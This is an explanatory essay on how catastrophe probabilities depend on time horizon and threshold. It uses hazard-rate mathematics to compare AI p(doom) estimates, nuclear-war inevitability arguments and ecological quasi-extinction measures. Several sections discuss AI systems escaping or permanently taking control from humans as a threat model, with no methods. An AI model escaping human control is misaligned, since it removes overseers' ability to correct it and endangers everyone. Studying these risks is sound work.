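# Time horizons in AI catastrophe risk: the chance by a given date and the chance of it ever happening

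## Two ways of stating a catastrophe probability

People who worry about artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will kill everyone, bring down civilization, or permanently take control from humans. This estimate is informally called p(doom), which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains as shorthand for a best guess at the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. People differ on what counts as doom and on how long a period the estimate covers, and many never state the period. Engineers who rate machine parts and ecologists who study endangered species had to decide how to specify the period long ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

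A catastrophe probability can cover a fixed period or have no end date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gave the first kind when he wrote about the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the post in full. The podcaster Lex Fridman gave the second kind in June 2024, when he introduced the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and summed up Yampolskiy's view as an "almost 100% chance that AGI will eventually destroy human civilization". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a human across all kinds of tasks.

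Yampolskiy is more careful about time than the summary suggests. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, when Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys civilization, Yampolskiy first replied, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman offered a hundred years. Yampolskiy gave no percentage but compared lasting control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine, saying that developers may keep up for a while but not indefinitely.

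Hubinger and Yampolskiy do not contradict each other, because a person could hold that the chance is 10% over ten years and close to 100% over all of time. Someone could also accept Yampolskiy's conclusion and put the chance for the next decade at 0.1%. Hubinger's figure is a finite-horizon probability, the chance that the catastrophe happens by a stated date or within a stated length of time, called the horizon. The figure in Fridman's introduction is an eventual probability, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens. "Eventual" means only that there is no end date, so an eventual probability can be anything from zero to one.

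### Hazard and survival

What connects the two kinds of figure is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the exact version. Take a short interval starting at time t. Find the probability that the failure falls inside it, given no failure before t. Divide by the length of the interval, and let that length shrink to zero. The entry covers items that nobody can repair, which suits extinction. (It also lists an older name for the same quantity, "force of mortality".)

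A hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Suppose the rate is 1% a year. Judged from today, the chance that the catastrophe happens in the hundredth year is only about 0.37%, because the world must first get through ninety-nine years without it. If the world gets through those years, the chance in the hundredth year is 1%. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the hazard rate as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by time t and f(t) is the corresponding probability density.

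The denominator is the survival probability, S(t), the chance of getting past time t without the catastrophe. NIST's *Reliability or survival function* gives F(t) = 1 − S(t), because a unit has either failed by time t or it has not. F(t) is the engineering notation for the finite-horizon probability.

To get from the hazard rate to survival, cut the period into many short steps of length Δ. The chance of surviving one step, having survived all the earlier ones, is 1 − hΔ. The chance of surviving the whole period is the product of all these factors. This is the ordinary multiplication rule, and it needs no assumption that the steps are independent, since each factor already takes the earlier survival as given. For a very small number x, 1 − x is nearly e^(−x), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So the product becomes e raised to minus the sum of all the little hazards. That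 sum is the cumulative hazard H(t), the hazard rate added up over the period (an integral, when the steps shrink to nothing). Hence:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

F(t) = 1 − S(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t))

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies these formulas to an AI catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Conversely, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. A cumulative hazard can exceed one because it is a running total rather than a probability.

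The eventual probability is the limit of F(t) as t goes to infinity, which equals 1 − e^(−H(∞)). It is less than one unless the cumulative hazard grows without bound rather than leveling off at a finite total.

### A constant 1% a year

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is constant. If it is 0.01 a year, the cumulative hazard after t years is 0.01 × t.

| Horizon | Cumulative hazard | Survival probability | Probability of catastrophe by then |
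|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 50 years | 0.5 | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 100 years | 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 300 years | 3 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| No end date | unlimited | 0 | 100% |

Adding up the yearly risks is a close approximation over ten years, giving 10% where the formula gives 9.5%. Over a hundred years, it gives 100%, while the true figure is 63%. Even though the average wait for a catastrophe is exactly a hundred years, there is a 37% chance of getting through the century without one.

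All the entries in the last column describe the same danger over different time horizons. Someone could accurately quote 1% to reassure people or 100% to alarm them, so a percentage from that column is close to useless without its horizon.

Hubinger's figure is close to the ten-year row. A probability above 10% over ten years requires a cumulative hazard above 0.105, an average of a little over 1% a year. But a constant rate doesn't describe Hubinger's view well. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger later said that the risk from currently available models is low, so on this view most of the decade's hazard must come from systems that do not exist yet. The ten-year probability does not depend on how the hazard is spread over the decade, and it does not determine the risk in later years. An exact 10% for the decade would also be the eventual probability if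 the hazard fell to zero in 2036, but the eventual probability would be 100% if the hazard continued at 1% a year forever. A finite-horizon figure therefore gives only a minimum for the eventual probability, since the chance that something ever happens cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens by 2036.

### Four claims that sound alike

**"It will happen eventually."** This is a claim of certainty with no date attached. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives its barest form, the "Fundamental Thesis of Security", which holds that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." A failure would confirm this thesis, but no period of safe operation, however long, could count against it.

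The argument for the claim also falls short of proving it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Yampolskiy's case on the podcast into numbered premises: permanent safety would need the most complex software ever written to run with zero bugs for a hundred years or more; no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs; and formal verification, the mathematical checking of code, approaches full certainty but never reaches it. The conclusion is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Even if every premise is true, they show only that the chance of failure is above zero. Failure is certain only if the hazard keeps adding up without limit, which none of the premises establishes. There is also a gap between a bug and the end of civilization, which Fridman called "a big leap". Yampolskiy answered that damage grows with capability, and that today's systems do limited harm when they fail because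 they aren't capable of more. That is a reason to expect worse failures from stronger systems, but it doesn't show that one of those failures must end civilization.

**"The chance that it ever happens is p."** This statement gives a probability, which can be less than one, but no date. The figures that circulate as p(doom) look like claims of this kind, though the people who gave them may have had a century or their own lifetimes in mind. Scribner lists 99.99% for Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, none with a time horizon.

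Leaving out the time horizon makes estimates hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) introduces the debate with odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" and then reports Hubinger's dated estimate. If Hinton's range covers all of future time, he may well be more hopeful than Hubinger, whose 10% covers only the years to 2036. If it covers five years, Hinton is much more alarmed. Hinton calls any such number a wild guess.

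**"The chance by date T is p."** Hubinger's statement takes this form, and its meaning depends on the date. Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Coxon's period ends around the end of 2030 and Hubinger's in September 2036. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* confuses the two by placing the 10% "this decade", though the article below it keeps Hubinger's wording. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4.4% falls before the end of 2030, less than half the summary's figure. The share is smaller still if most of the danger lies in later systems.

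**"If anyone builds such a system, the chance is p."** This claim depends on a condition instead of a date. Lawfare quotes a well-known example from the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." This makes catastrophe nearly certain if the condition is met, but gives no probability that it will happen by 2036, by any other year, or ever. Someone could accept the claim and still expect no catastrophe, because they think nobody will build such a system or that the techniques will have changed by then. Yampolskiy's bleak forecast on the podcast has the same condition, which Fridman's "almost 100%" leaves out. The forecast begins "If we create general superintelligences", and Yampolskiy goes on to advise against creating them.

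Turning a conditional claim into a dated one also requires judging how likely someone is to build the system by the date T, and how soon catastrophe would follow. The probability of catastrophe by T through this route is the probability that someone builds the system by T, times the probability that the catastrophe also happens by T if they do. If the system is 20% likely to exist by T and 90% likely to be fatal once built, the probability of catastrophe by T is at most 18%. It is lower if the harm might not occur until after T.

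In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. The first 65% is the chance that building the relevant systems becomes feasible by that year. If that is taken as given, the same beliefs imply a chance of about 8%, more than half as high again. Carlsmith describes the numbers as subjective and unstable, and adds that they would be higher for later dates or if the advanced systems were assumed to be built.

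The time horizon is easier to overlook when the steps have no dates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its probability from a similar chain: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, and it turns out either misaligned or impossible to correct. The paper adds that whoever fills in the numbers must also assess the time horizon T. The chance that transformative AI arrives is a chance by some date, so if T is left out, each reader will supply a different one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a fuller list of what an application must define along with its probability: the event, the deployment context, the temporal scope, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number.

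Stating the horizon clears up the confusion but doesn't show which horizon to use, or whether to use one at all. In the earlier example, the hazard was a constant 1% a year. A policy that permanently cuts it to 0.1% a year lowers the hundred-year probability from 63% to under 10%, but the eventual probability stays at 100%. AQ different policy that does nothing for ten years and then ends the hazard completely leaves the ten-year probability unchanged, but lowers the eventual probability from 100% to 9.5%. Both policies are large improvements, yet each appears to achieve nothing under one reasonable way of stating the risk. Which figure should guide an assessment depends on whether its purpose is to approve one deployment, set a limit for a company, or decide whether humanity should build a technology at all.

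## When a small repeated risk makes catastrophe certain

The usual argument for an eventual probability of 100% is an analogy with games of chance. Anyone who keeps rolling a die will roll a six sooner or later. Likewise, if every year brings some risk of nuclear war, or of an AI system escaping human control, the catastrophe seems certain to happen at some unknown date.

The argument has three premises: there is some risk in every period, the risk does not fall fast enough, and the exposure (the time or use over which risk builds up) never ends. People who make the argument tend to defend the first premise, which is the easiest to grant and the least important. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, treats this premise as nearly sufficient, claiming that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough". That is true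 of a die, which has the same six faces on every roll, but it isn't true in general.

### The exact condition

Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the probability in the second year if the first passes safely, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), this product is never larger than e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If the sum of the yearly probabilities grows without limit, the chance of surviving n years goes to zero as n grows, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

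Now suppose the yearly probabilities add up to a finite total. Then from some year onward, the remaining probabilities sum to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a world that reaches that year has a better than even chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Unless an earlier year was certain to be fatal, the world also has some chance of reaching that year, so its chance of escaping forever is above zero.

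The same holds in continuous time: catastrophe is certain if the cumulative hazard is infinite, and only then.

A hazard rate can fall toward zero and still add up to an infinite total. Take a rate of 1/(1+t) per year, where t is the number of years from now. The cumulative hazard is ln(1+t), which has no upper limit, and the survival probability is 1/(1+t), which goes to zero. If the rate is 1/(1+t)² instead, the cumulative hazard is 1 − 1/(1+t), which stays below one, so the survival probability stays above e^(−1), or about 37%.

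| Years from now | Rate 1/(1+t) | Survival | Rate 1/(1+t)² | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 40.7% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 | 37.2% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 36.8% |
| No end date | falls to 0 | 0 | falls to 0 | 36.8% |

Catastrophe can be certain in the long run but unlikely within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Dividing the first rate by a hundred gives 0.01/(1+t), which starts at 1% a year. The total is still infinite, so catastrophe is still certain, but its probability is only 4.5% after a century and takes 2¹⁰⁰ years, about 10³⁰, to reach 50%. The rate 1/(1+t)² leaves a 37% chance of escaping forever, but it gives a 39% chance of catastrophe in the first year. Someone who asked only whether catastrophe was certain would prefer this second world, even though it is far more dangerous for people alive now.

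### Nuclear roulette

The longest-running argument about inevitability is about nuclear war. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said that scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He gave this ten years at most if there was no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union accelerated, and other countries joined in. Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, wrote that Snow posited in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". But Snow's forecast depended on those conditions, and he predicted only that some bombs would go off, which need not mean a war.

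In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban, so Snow's conditions did not fully hold, and the decade without an explosion is weaker evidence against his claim than it seems. The unconditional version of the claim better describes what later campaigners said. Nye quotes Helen Caldicott, a leader of the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, who wrote in 1984 that the buildup "will make nuclear war a mathematical certainty".

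Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, made a fuller case in *Nuclear War*, an essay of the 1980s. He describes a player who loads one bullet into a revolver, then repeatedly spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. With six chambers the player can expect to live three times as long as with two. With 600 chambers and one pull a day, the chance of dying in the first month is only about 5%. But extra chambers only delay the player's death if the game continues indefinitely.

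Hellman then lists the trigger pulls in nuclear deterrence. They include every small war that touches the interests of the great powers, every missile that strays off course and every false alert. The United States had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, which makes that crisis equivalent to one pull of the trigger on a revolver with two or three chambers. Hellman concludes that these risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century. Hellman grants that freezing the arsenals would help, but argues that war would remain inevitable even if they were frozen or cut by half. Hellman sees abandoning the whole mentality of war as the only remedy.

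The revolver is a good model of a constant hazard, but the result can change if the player adds chambers between pulls. Suppose the gun has two chambers for the first pull, three for the second, four for the third and so on. The chance of surviving n pulls is then 1/(n+1), which approaches zero as n grows, so death is still certain. If the gun instead has 4, 9, 16 and 25 chambers, continuing through the squares, the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half. Hellman is right that a single increase in the number of chambers only delays death, but if the number keeps growing fast enough, the player has a chance of surviving forever.

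Hellman's later work acknowledges that the constant rate is a simplification. In the chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at roughly 1% a year, and refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without a period of time. Hellman also notes that the risk has varied enormously. The worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in sixty-six years of deterrence. But since nobody knows when the next such month will come, Hellman spreads the future risk evenly.

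This is a sensible way to estimate the risk over one lifetime. At 1% a year, a child who lives for eighty-five years has a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war. Over all of time, however, assuming any constant rate above zero makes a war certain, whatever the evidence. In a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman gives a related warning that a yearly risk of one in a thousand does not mean we can expect to survive a thousand years, because the risk changes.

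### Loaded dice

Nye, a political scientist who was in charge of nonproliferation policy under President Carter, first answered the inevitability argument in a 1986 book and returned to it after Russia invaded Ukraine. In Nye's account, abolitionists point out that ten flips of a coin give a 99.9% chance of at least one head. That figure is correct, but the next one, that a 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99% after 8,000 years, is too high. Since 8,000 years contain 200 forty-year periods and 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, the probability is about 87%, and it would take about 18,300 years to reach 99%. Nye had used the same 99% figure a year earlier in a newspaper column, which appeared in The Strategist as *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022).

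This slip doesn't affect the dispute, since a constant rate leads to 100% either way. A more important mistake appears in Nye's summary of the abolitionist case, which adds that even if we halve the risk every year, we never get to zero. This is true, but it doesn't make catastrophe inevitable. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and the probability that catastrophe ever happens is also about 2%.

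Nye himself objects that human decisions, unlike coin flips, are not independent, because one outcome changes the odds of the next. War was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, when the crisis taught or frightened the leaders on both sides.

Dependence between years does not by itself defeat the argument, because each yearly probability in the product already takes the past into account. A loaded die will still show a six eventually if every throw has at least a one in a thousand chance of it. To defeat the argument, Nye needs leaders to keep learning and the lessons not to fade. A single lesson, however frightening, lowers the yearly risk only once, and if the risk then stays at that level, catastrophe is still certain eventually.

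The evidence that leaders kept learning is mixed. The Stanford University handout lists three American actions between 1960 and 2010 that could have started a crisis over Cuba: placing missiles in Turkey, threatening in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and planning a missile defense system in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a full crisis, which supports Nye's view. But Hellman points out that leaders who had fully learned the lesson of 1962 would not have taken the other two risks, and he treats the two considerations as roughly canceling out. Weiner (2023), responding to Nye, suggests that past near misses may have ended safely through luck rather than wise choices, as the scholar Benoît Pelopidas has argued. If so, the decades without a nuclear war since 1962 are weak evidence that the hazard has been falling.

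### Garwin's 5%

The best support for Nye's position is a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. In a discussion that *Harper's Magazine* published in June 1985, Garwin supposed that the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and that each year we reduce it to 80% of the previous year's level. The yearly risks are 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, and they add up to 1% / (1 − 0.8), or 5%. The exact eventual probability is 4.9%. Nye comments that we can live moral lives with that probability.

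Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) proved in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the yearly risk falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war is below one, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability is one if the risk doesn't fall, or if the yearly percentage cut itself shrinks at a constant rate. For example, if governments cut the risk by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, a risk that starts at 1% a year levels off near 0.65%, so war is eventually certain. The percentage cut can shrink without making war certain, but only if it shrinks gradually, as it does when the risk follows the path 1/(1+t)².

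Avenhaus and colleagues also found that the reduction factor matters more than the starting risk. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the eventual probability is about 9.5%. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the eventual probability is 63%, and halving the starting risk would lower it only to 39%.

Garwin's path requires the yearly probability of nuclear war to fall to about one in a million by 2026, forty-one years after the calculation, and to one in a hundred million by around 2047. The latter is Hellman's figure for the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Hellman still estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, and Rendall thinks the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Both figures depend heavily on judgments about near misses and could easily be off by a factor of ten, but they are still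 thousands of times higher than Garwin's path allows. His calculation refutes the claim that nuclear war must happen, but it gives little reason to think the real probability is 5%.

Rendall cites Avenhaus and colleagues to support the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, although they prove that war is not inevitable if the yearly risk falls by a constant factor each year. Rendall also makes the more careful claim that catastrophe is inevitable "if nothing is done". That is correct if doing nothing leaves the yearly risk above some fixed level greater than zero.

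### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) start by assuming that failure is inevitable. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that keeps getting more powerful. If a safety failure is certain, if failures get worse as the system gets stronger, and if safety measures postpone the first failure until the system is stronger, then safety measures do more harm than good.

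They use "failure" to mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far short of extinction. They do not claim the same certainty about extinction, and later in the paper they call it implausible that anyone could be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, because a superintelligent system might ignore humans. So even readers who accept every premise have no reason to put the eventual probability of extinction at 100%.

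Even the smaller failure may not be certain if safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will, and the condition on the cumulative hazard is a useful test of each.

They call the first reason "bottlenecking". Safety measures depend on fallible people, regulators and physical off-switches, and each of these can realistically be only so reliable. If that cap is real, the hazard rate has a floor, and failure is eventually certain as long as the exposure continues. But a cap on the reliability of each safeguard does not put the same cap on all of them together. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million. Safeguards with a common weakness, such as the same careless operator, will fail together much more often. So the disagreement is over whether developers can keep adding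 safeguards that fail for different reasons.

The "perfection barrier" is the idea that each further step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. If a step that is ten times as hard takes ten times as long, the hazard might be 1% a year for ten years, 0.1% for the next hundred, and 0.01% for the next thousand. Each stage adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, so the total grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. If each stage took only five times as long as the one before, the stages would add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2 and an eventual probability of failure of 18%.

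But the time each safety improvement takes also depends on the effort put into it. If resources for safety grow by a fixed percentage each year, each tenfold increase in effort takes the same number of years, and so does each tenfold cut in the hazard. As in Garwin's case, the total hazard is then finite. The perfection barrier therefore makes failure certain only if safety work cannot keep growing this way until the remaining risk is negligible.

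AI might improve safety as fast as it increases danger, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that the balance between the two would fluctuate at random and that danger would eventually get ahead. They write, "Given a long enough timeline, even a stable equilibrium will eventually be disrupted". This is right if the margin of safety stays about the same size while the fluctuations continue. If the margin grows faster than the fluctuations do, danger may never catch up. They reply that harm is easier than protection because it needs no precision. That is a reason to expect a narrow margin, but it doesn't prove that the margin can never widen.

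In a footnote, they acknowledge another weakness in their advice against safety measures. Once the climber is high enough that any fall would kill her, a higher fall is no worse, and the chalk gives her more time alive even if she is certain to fall.

### A machine that must never slip

Roman Yampolskiy, whose zero-bugs argument did not show that failure is certain, still compares AI safety to perpetual motion. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called the goal a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, however advanced it becomes, whoever interacts with it, and even if somebody hacks it. When the host asked about his well-known figure of 99%, Yampolskiy replied that it represents the impossibility of controlling superintelligence and isn't meant as an exact percentage. He said that if somebody builds such a system, "then it's a question of time".

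In an interview with Info-Tech, Yampolskiy also explained why the figure is not 100%. His first reason was "I could be wrong", because one of the arguments or proofs might contain a mistake. The missing fraction of a percent is thus mostly doubt about the argument. This doubt alone is enough to keep an eventual probability below 100%, because a person who isn't sure that the hazard stays above zero can't be sure that it adds up without limit.

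The comparison with perpetual motion assumes what it is meant to prove. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that produces work from nothing, but no known law sets a minimum rate of catastrophic AI failures. Yampolskiy's claim that the hazard will rise is a better argument. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the gap between human and machine intelligence eventually becomes too large, and that defenders have to protect an infinite surface while attackers need only one exploit. If he is right, each new generation of systems is harder to control than the last. A hazard that keeps rising has an infinite total, and the catastrophe would probably come early. But this is a prediction about capability and control, and it needs evidence about both, which the comparison with perpetual motion does not provide.

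*Designing for perpetual control*, a forum post, applies the argument to self-modification. An autonomous machine that keeps learning keeps changing its internal state, so if only a tiny fraction of the possible paths are safe, the post argues, the machine will eventually end up on an unsafe one. This follows if the changes are random, or if the chance of an unsafe change each year never drops below some fixed positive amount. But the number of unsafe paths doesn't establish either condition. Most of the possible sequences of steps along a cliff path end in a fall, yet walkers get home because they don't choose their steps at random. A machine that checks each change before making it, and gets better at checking, could in principle have a finite cumulative hazard, though whether anyone can build one is an open question.

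A reader commenting on *Designing for perpetual control* objected that humanity is a perpetual learning machine too, so the same logic applies to humans without AI. The reader added that more intelligence brings both greater dangers and greater means of dealing with them. This is a good objection to using inevitability as a reason for or against building AI. If the eventual probability of self-destruction is 100% with or without AI, the choice has to depend on how fast the risk builds up in each case.

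### Ending the exposure

The best reply to all these arguments is to dispute the third premise. Even a constant yearly risk doesn't make catastrophe certain if something may end the risk first. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance per year until a permanent solution arrives, and that the solution has a 4% chance per year. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is the chance that it comes before the solution, which is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

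Several of the writers who expect catastrophe allow that the exposure may end before catastrophe comes. Rendall concedes that if the risk of nuclear war is low enough, humanity may solve the problem before the war, or something else may destroy us first. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which are plateaus where something stops AI systems from becoming powerful enough to be a threat. Replying to critics in *AI Survival Stories*, they say they mean alignment failures "over thousands of years", a span in which nation-states would also pose serious risks of extinction. That is a very long time for the exposure to continue without a plateau or a solution.

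Deliberately stopping would also end the repeated risk. In a LessWrong forum thread about *AI Safety*, a reader objected that the doomed climber is a poor match for the many safety advocates who propose pausing or halting development. In terms of the example, they want the climber to come down. Yampolskiy also wants development to stop, but told The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the ban must be permanent. He answered "Not doing things is very easy" when asked whether humanity could stop at simpler tools.

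A ban on superintelligence is easy to keep for a year. But a ban that must hold forever is open to the same argument as a safety system that must work forever, because one successful violation could be enough. If the ban has a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Hellman similarly noted that even destroying every nuclear weapon would not remove the danger, because people would still know how to make new ones. A ban may well have a much lower annual risk of failure than an attempt at control, which would be a strong reason to prefer it, but its supporters then have to argue about the size of that risk, as everyone else does.

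The inevitability argument still constrains permanent policies. No arrangement with a fixed minimum risk per year can last forever, and a one-time improvement only lengthens the expected wait. Hellman reports that James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, said the country would need to depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Anyone who takes that position, about nuclear weapons or about controlling superintelligent AI, has to explain what will keep reducing the risk or what will end the exposure.

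## Choosing the threshold that counts as catastrophe

The AI estimates discussed so far are about different events. Hubinger's 10% is the chance that AI kills all humans, Gan's formulas are for an irreversible loss of human control, and the failure that Cappelen and colleagues assume to be certain requires only 10,000 deaths. Giving all three the same horizon would not make them comparable. An AI accident could kill 10,000 people by 2036 while humans stay in control, and humans could also lose control by then without anyone being killed.

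Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by a given date also requires a way to date the catastrophe. The death of the last human would have a date, but a loss of control or a collapse of civilization may take years. Someone then has to choose a critical threshold, the level of some measured quantity at which the catastrophe counts as having happened. Ecologists have chosen such thresholds for wild populations since at least the early 1980s.

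### Why ecologists don't wait for the last animal

*Quasiextinction Probabilities as a Measure of Impact on Population Growth* (Ginzburg, Slobodkin and colleagues, 1982) proposed a standard language for environmental assessments that expresses harm to a population as its probability of quasi-extinction. It covered both finite and "infinite" time, which correspond to finite-horizon and eventual probabilities. *Reconstructibility of Density Dependence and the Conservative Assessment of Extinction Risks* (Ginzburg, Ferson and Akcakaya) later defined quasi-extinction as dying out or falling below some specified size. Ecologists usually set that size, called the quasi-extinction threshold, where they think recovery becomes very unlikely.

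One reason to set the threshold above zero is that small populations shrink differently from large ones. In a large population, individual luck averages out, and the population's size depends mostly on conditions that affect everyone, such as the weather. In a population of ten, a run of male births can lead to extinction, mates are hard to find, and inbreeding weakens the young. These effects speed up the final decline, so a model fitted to counts of a large population describes that decline badly. In *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting*, Holmes, Sabo and colleagues therefore forecast only declines to thresholds above the level where such effects become important.

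Another reason to set the threshold above zero is that many models multiply the population by a random positive factor each year. The result is never exactly zero, so extinction in such a model is impossible in any finite time, as *Estimating the risk of extinction* explains. A model population that starts at a million and halves every year has a 0% chance of extinction within a century, even though it ends the century as a tiny fraction of one animal. The chance that it falls below fifty animals is much more useful.

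A threshold can also mark the point at which somebody has to act. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* gives the example of a population size below which a recovering species might return to the endangered list. Falling below that size need not be a disaster, and the population may well recover.

### How far the threshold moves the answer

Ginzburg and colleagues simulated a cod population over 40 years, starting from about 265 fish, the number its environment could support. With their best estimate of how crowding affects the fish, the population had almost no chance of falling below 40 fish during that time, about a 50% chance of falling below 150, and a near certainty of falling below 265. Only the threshold differs between these results. The near certainty is almost useless as a measure of danger, since one slightly bad year is enough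 to take the population below its starting point.

The effect of the threshold depends on the horizon, as estimates for monarch butterflies show. The eastern North American population winters in Mexican forests, and biologists measure it by the area of forest it covers, which was about 2.2 hectares in the winter of 2014–15. *Quasi-extinction risk and population targets for the Eastern, migratory population of monarch* (Semmens et al., 2016) uses thresholds from 0.01 hectares, roughly one occupied tree, to 0.25 hectares. The probability of quasi-extinction ranged from 3% to 42% over ten years and from 16% to 62% over twenty, though the abstract gives 11% to 57% for twenty years. The choice of threshold therefore changes the ten-year probability by a factor of fourteen and the twenty-year probability by a factor of about four. A falling population takes longer to reach a lower threshold, so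 a longer horizon includes many declines that a shorter one misses.

An earlier study had put the risk to the same butterflies at about 5% over a century. It counted quasi-extinction only when fewer than 1,000 were left, and at typical winter densities 1,000 monarchs would cover a quarter of a square meter. Semmens and colleagues consider this threshold too optimistic for an insect that clusters to keep warm and has to find mates across half a continent. They attribute the difference between the two studies' estimates mainly to the threshold and to how the models handle uncertainty and year-to-year variation. But they say the true threshold is unknown. The monarch biologists on the team favored at least 0.05 hectares, and most preferred about 0.25 hectares.

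Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of population viability measures*, call the choice of threshold and horizon subjective. An arbitrary threshold is less of a problem when changing it barely affects the result. In *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral*, a study of a rare desert plant, the researchers set the threshold "conservatively but arbitrarily" at 200 plants and seeds, then found that raising it made little difference. Much lower thresholds greatly reduced the estimated risk, but the researchers considered them unrealistic. The monarch estimates, by contrast, change a great deal within the range of thresholds that experts find plausible.

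### The Red List's criterion E

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, or IUCN, uses a rule that fixes the event, the probability and the horizon together. Its Red List sorts species by their risk of extinction, and criterion E sets these minimums for the three threatened categories:

| Category | Probability of extinction in the wild | Horizon | Equivalent constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
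| Critically Endangered | at least 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years | 6.9% a year over 10 years |
| Endangered | at least 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years | 1.1% a year over 20 years |
| Vulnerable | at least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% a year over 100 years |

Because the horizon is longer for species with longer generations, the same hazard can put two species in different categories. At a constant 1% a year, a short-lived species has an 18% chance of extinction within twenty years, so it is Vulnerable but just misses Endangered. If a human generation is 27 years, three generations take 81 years, and 1% a year compounds to a 56% chance over that time, which would make humans Critically Endangered. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would by itself make humans at least Vulnerable.

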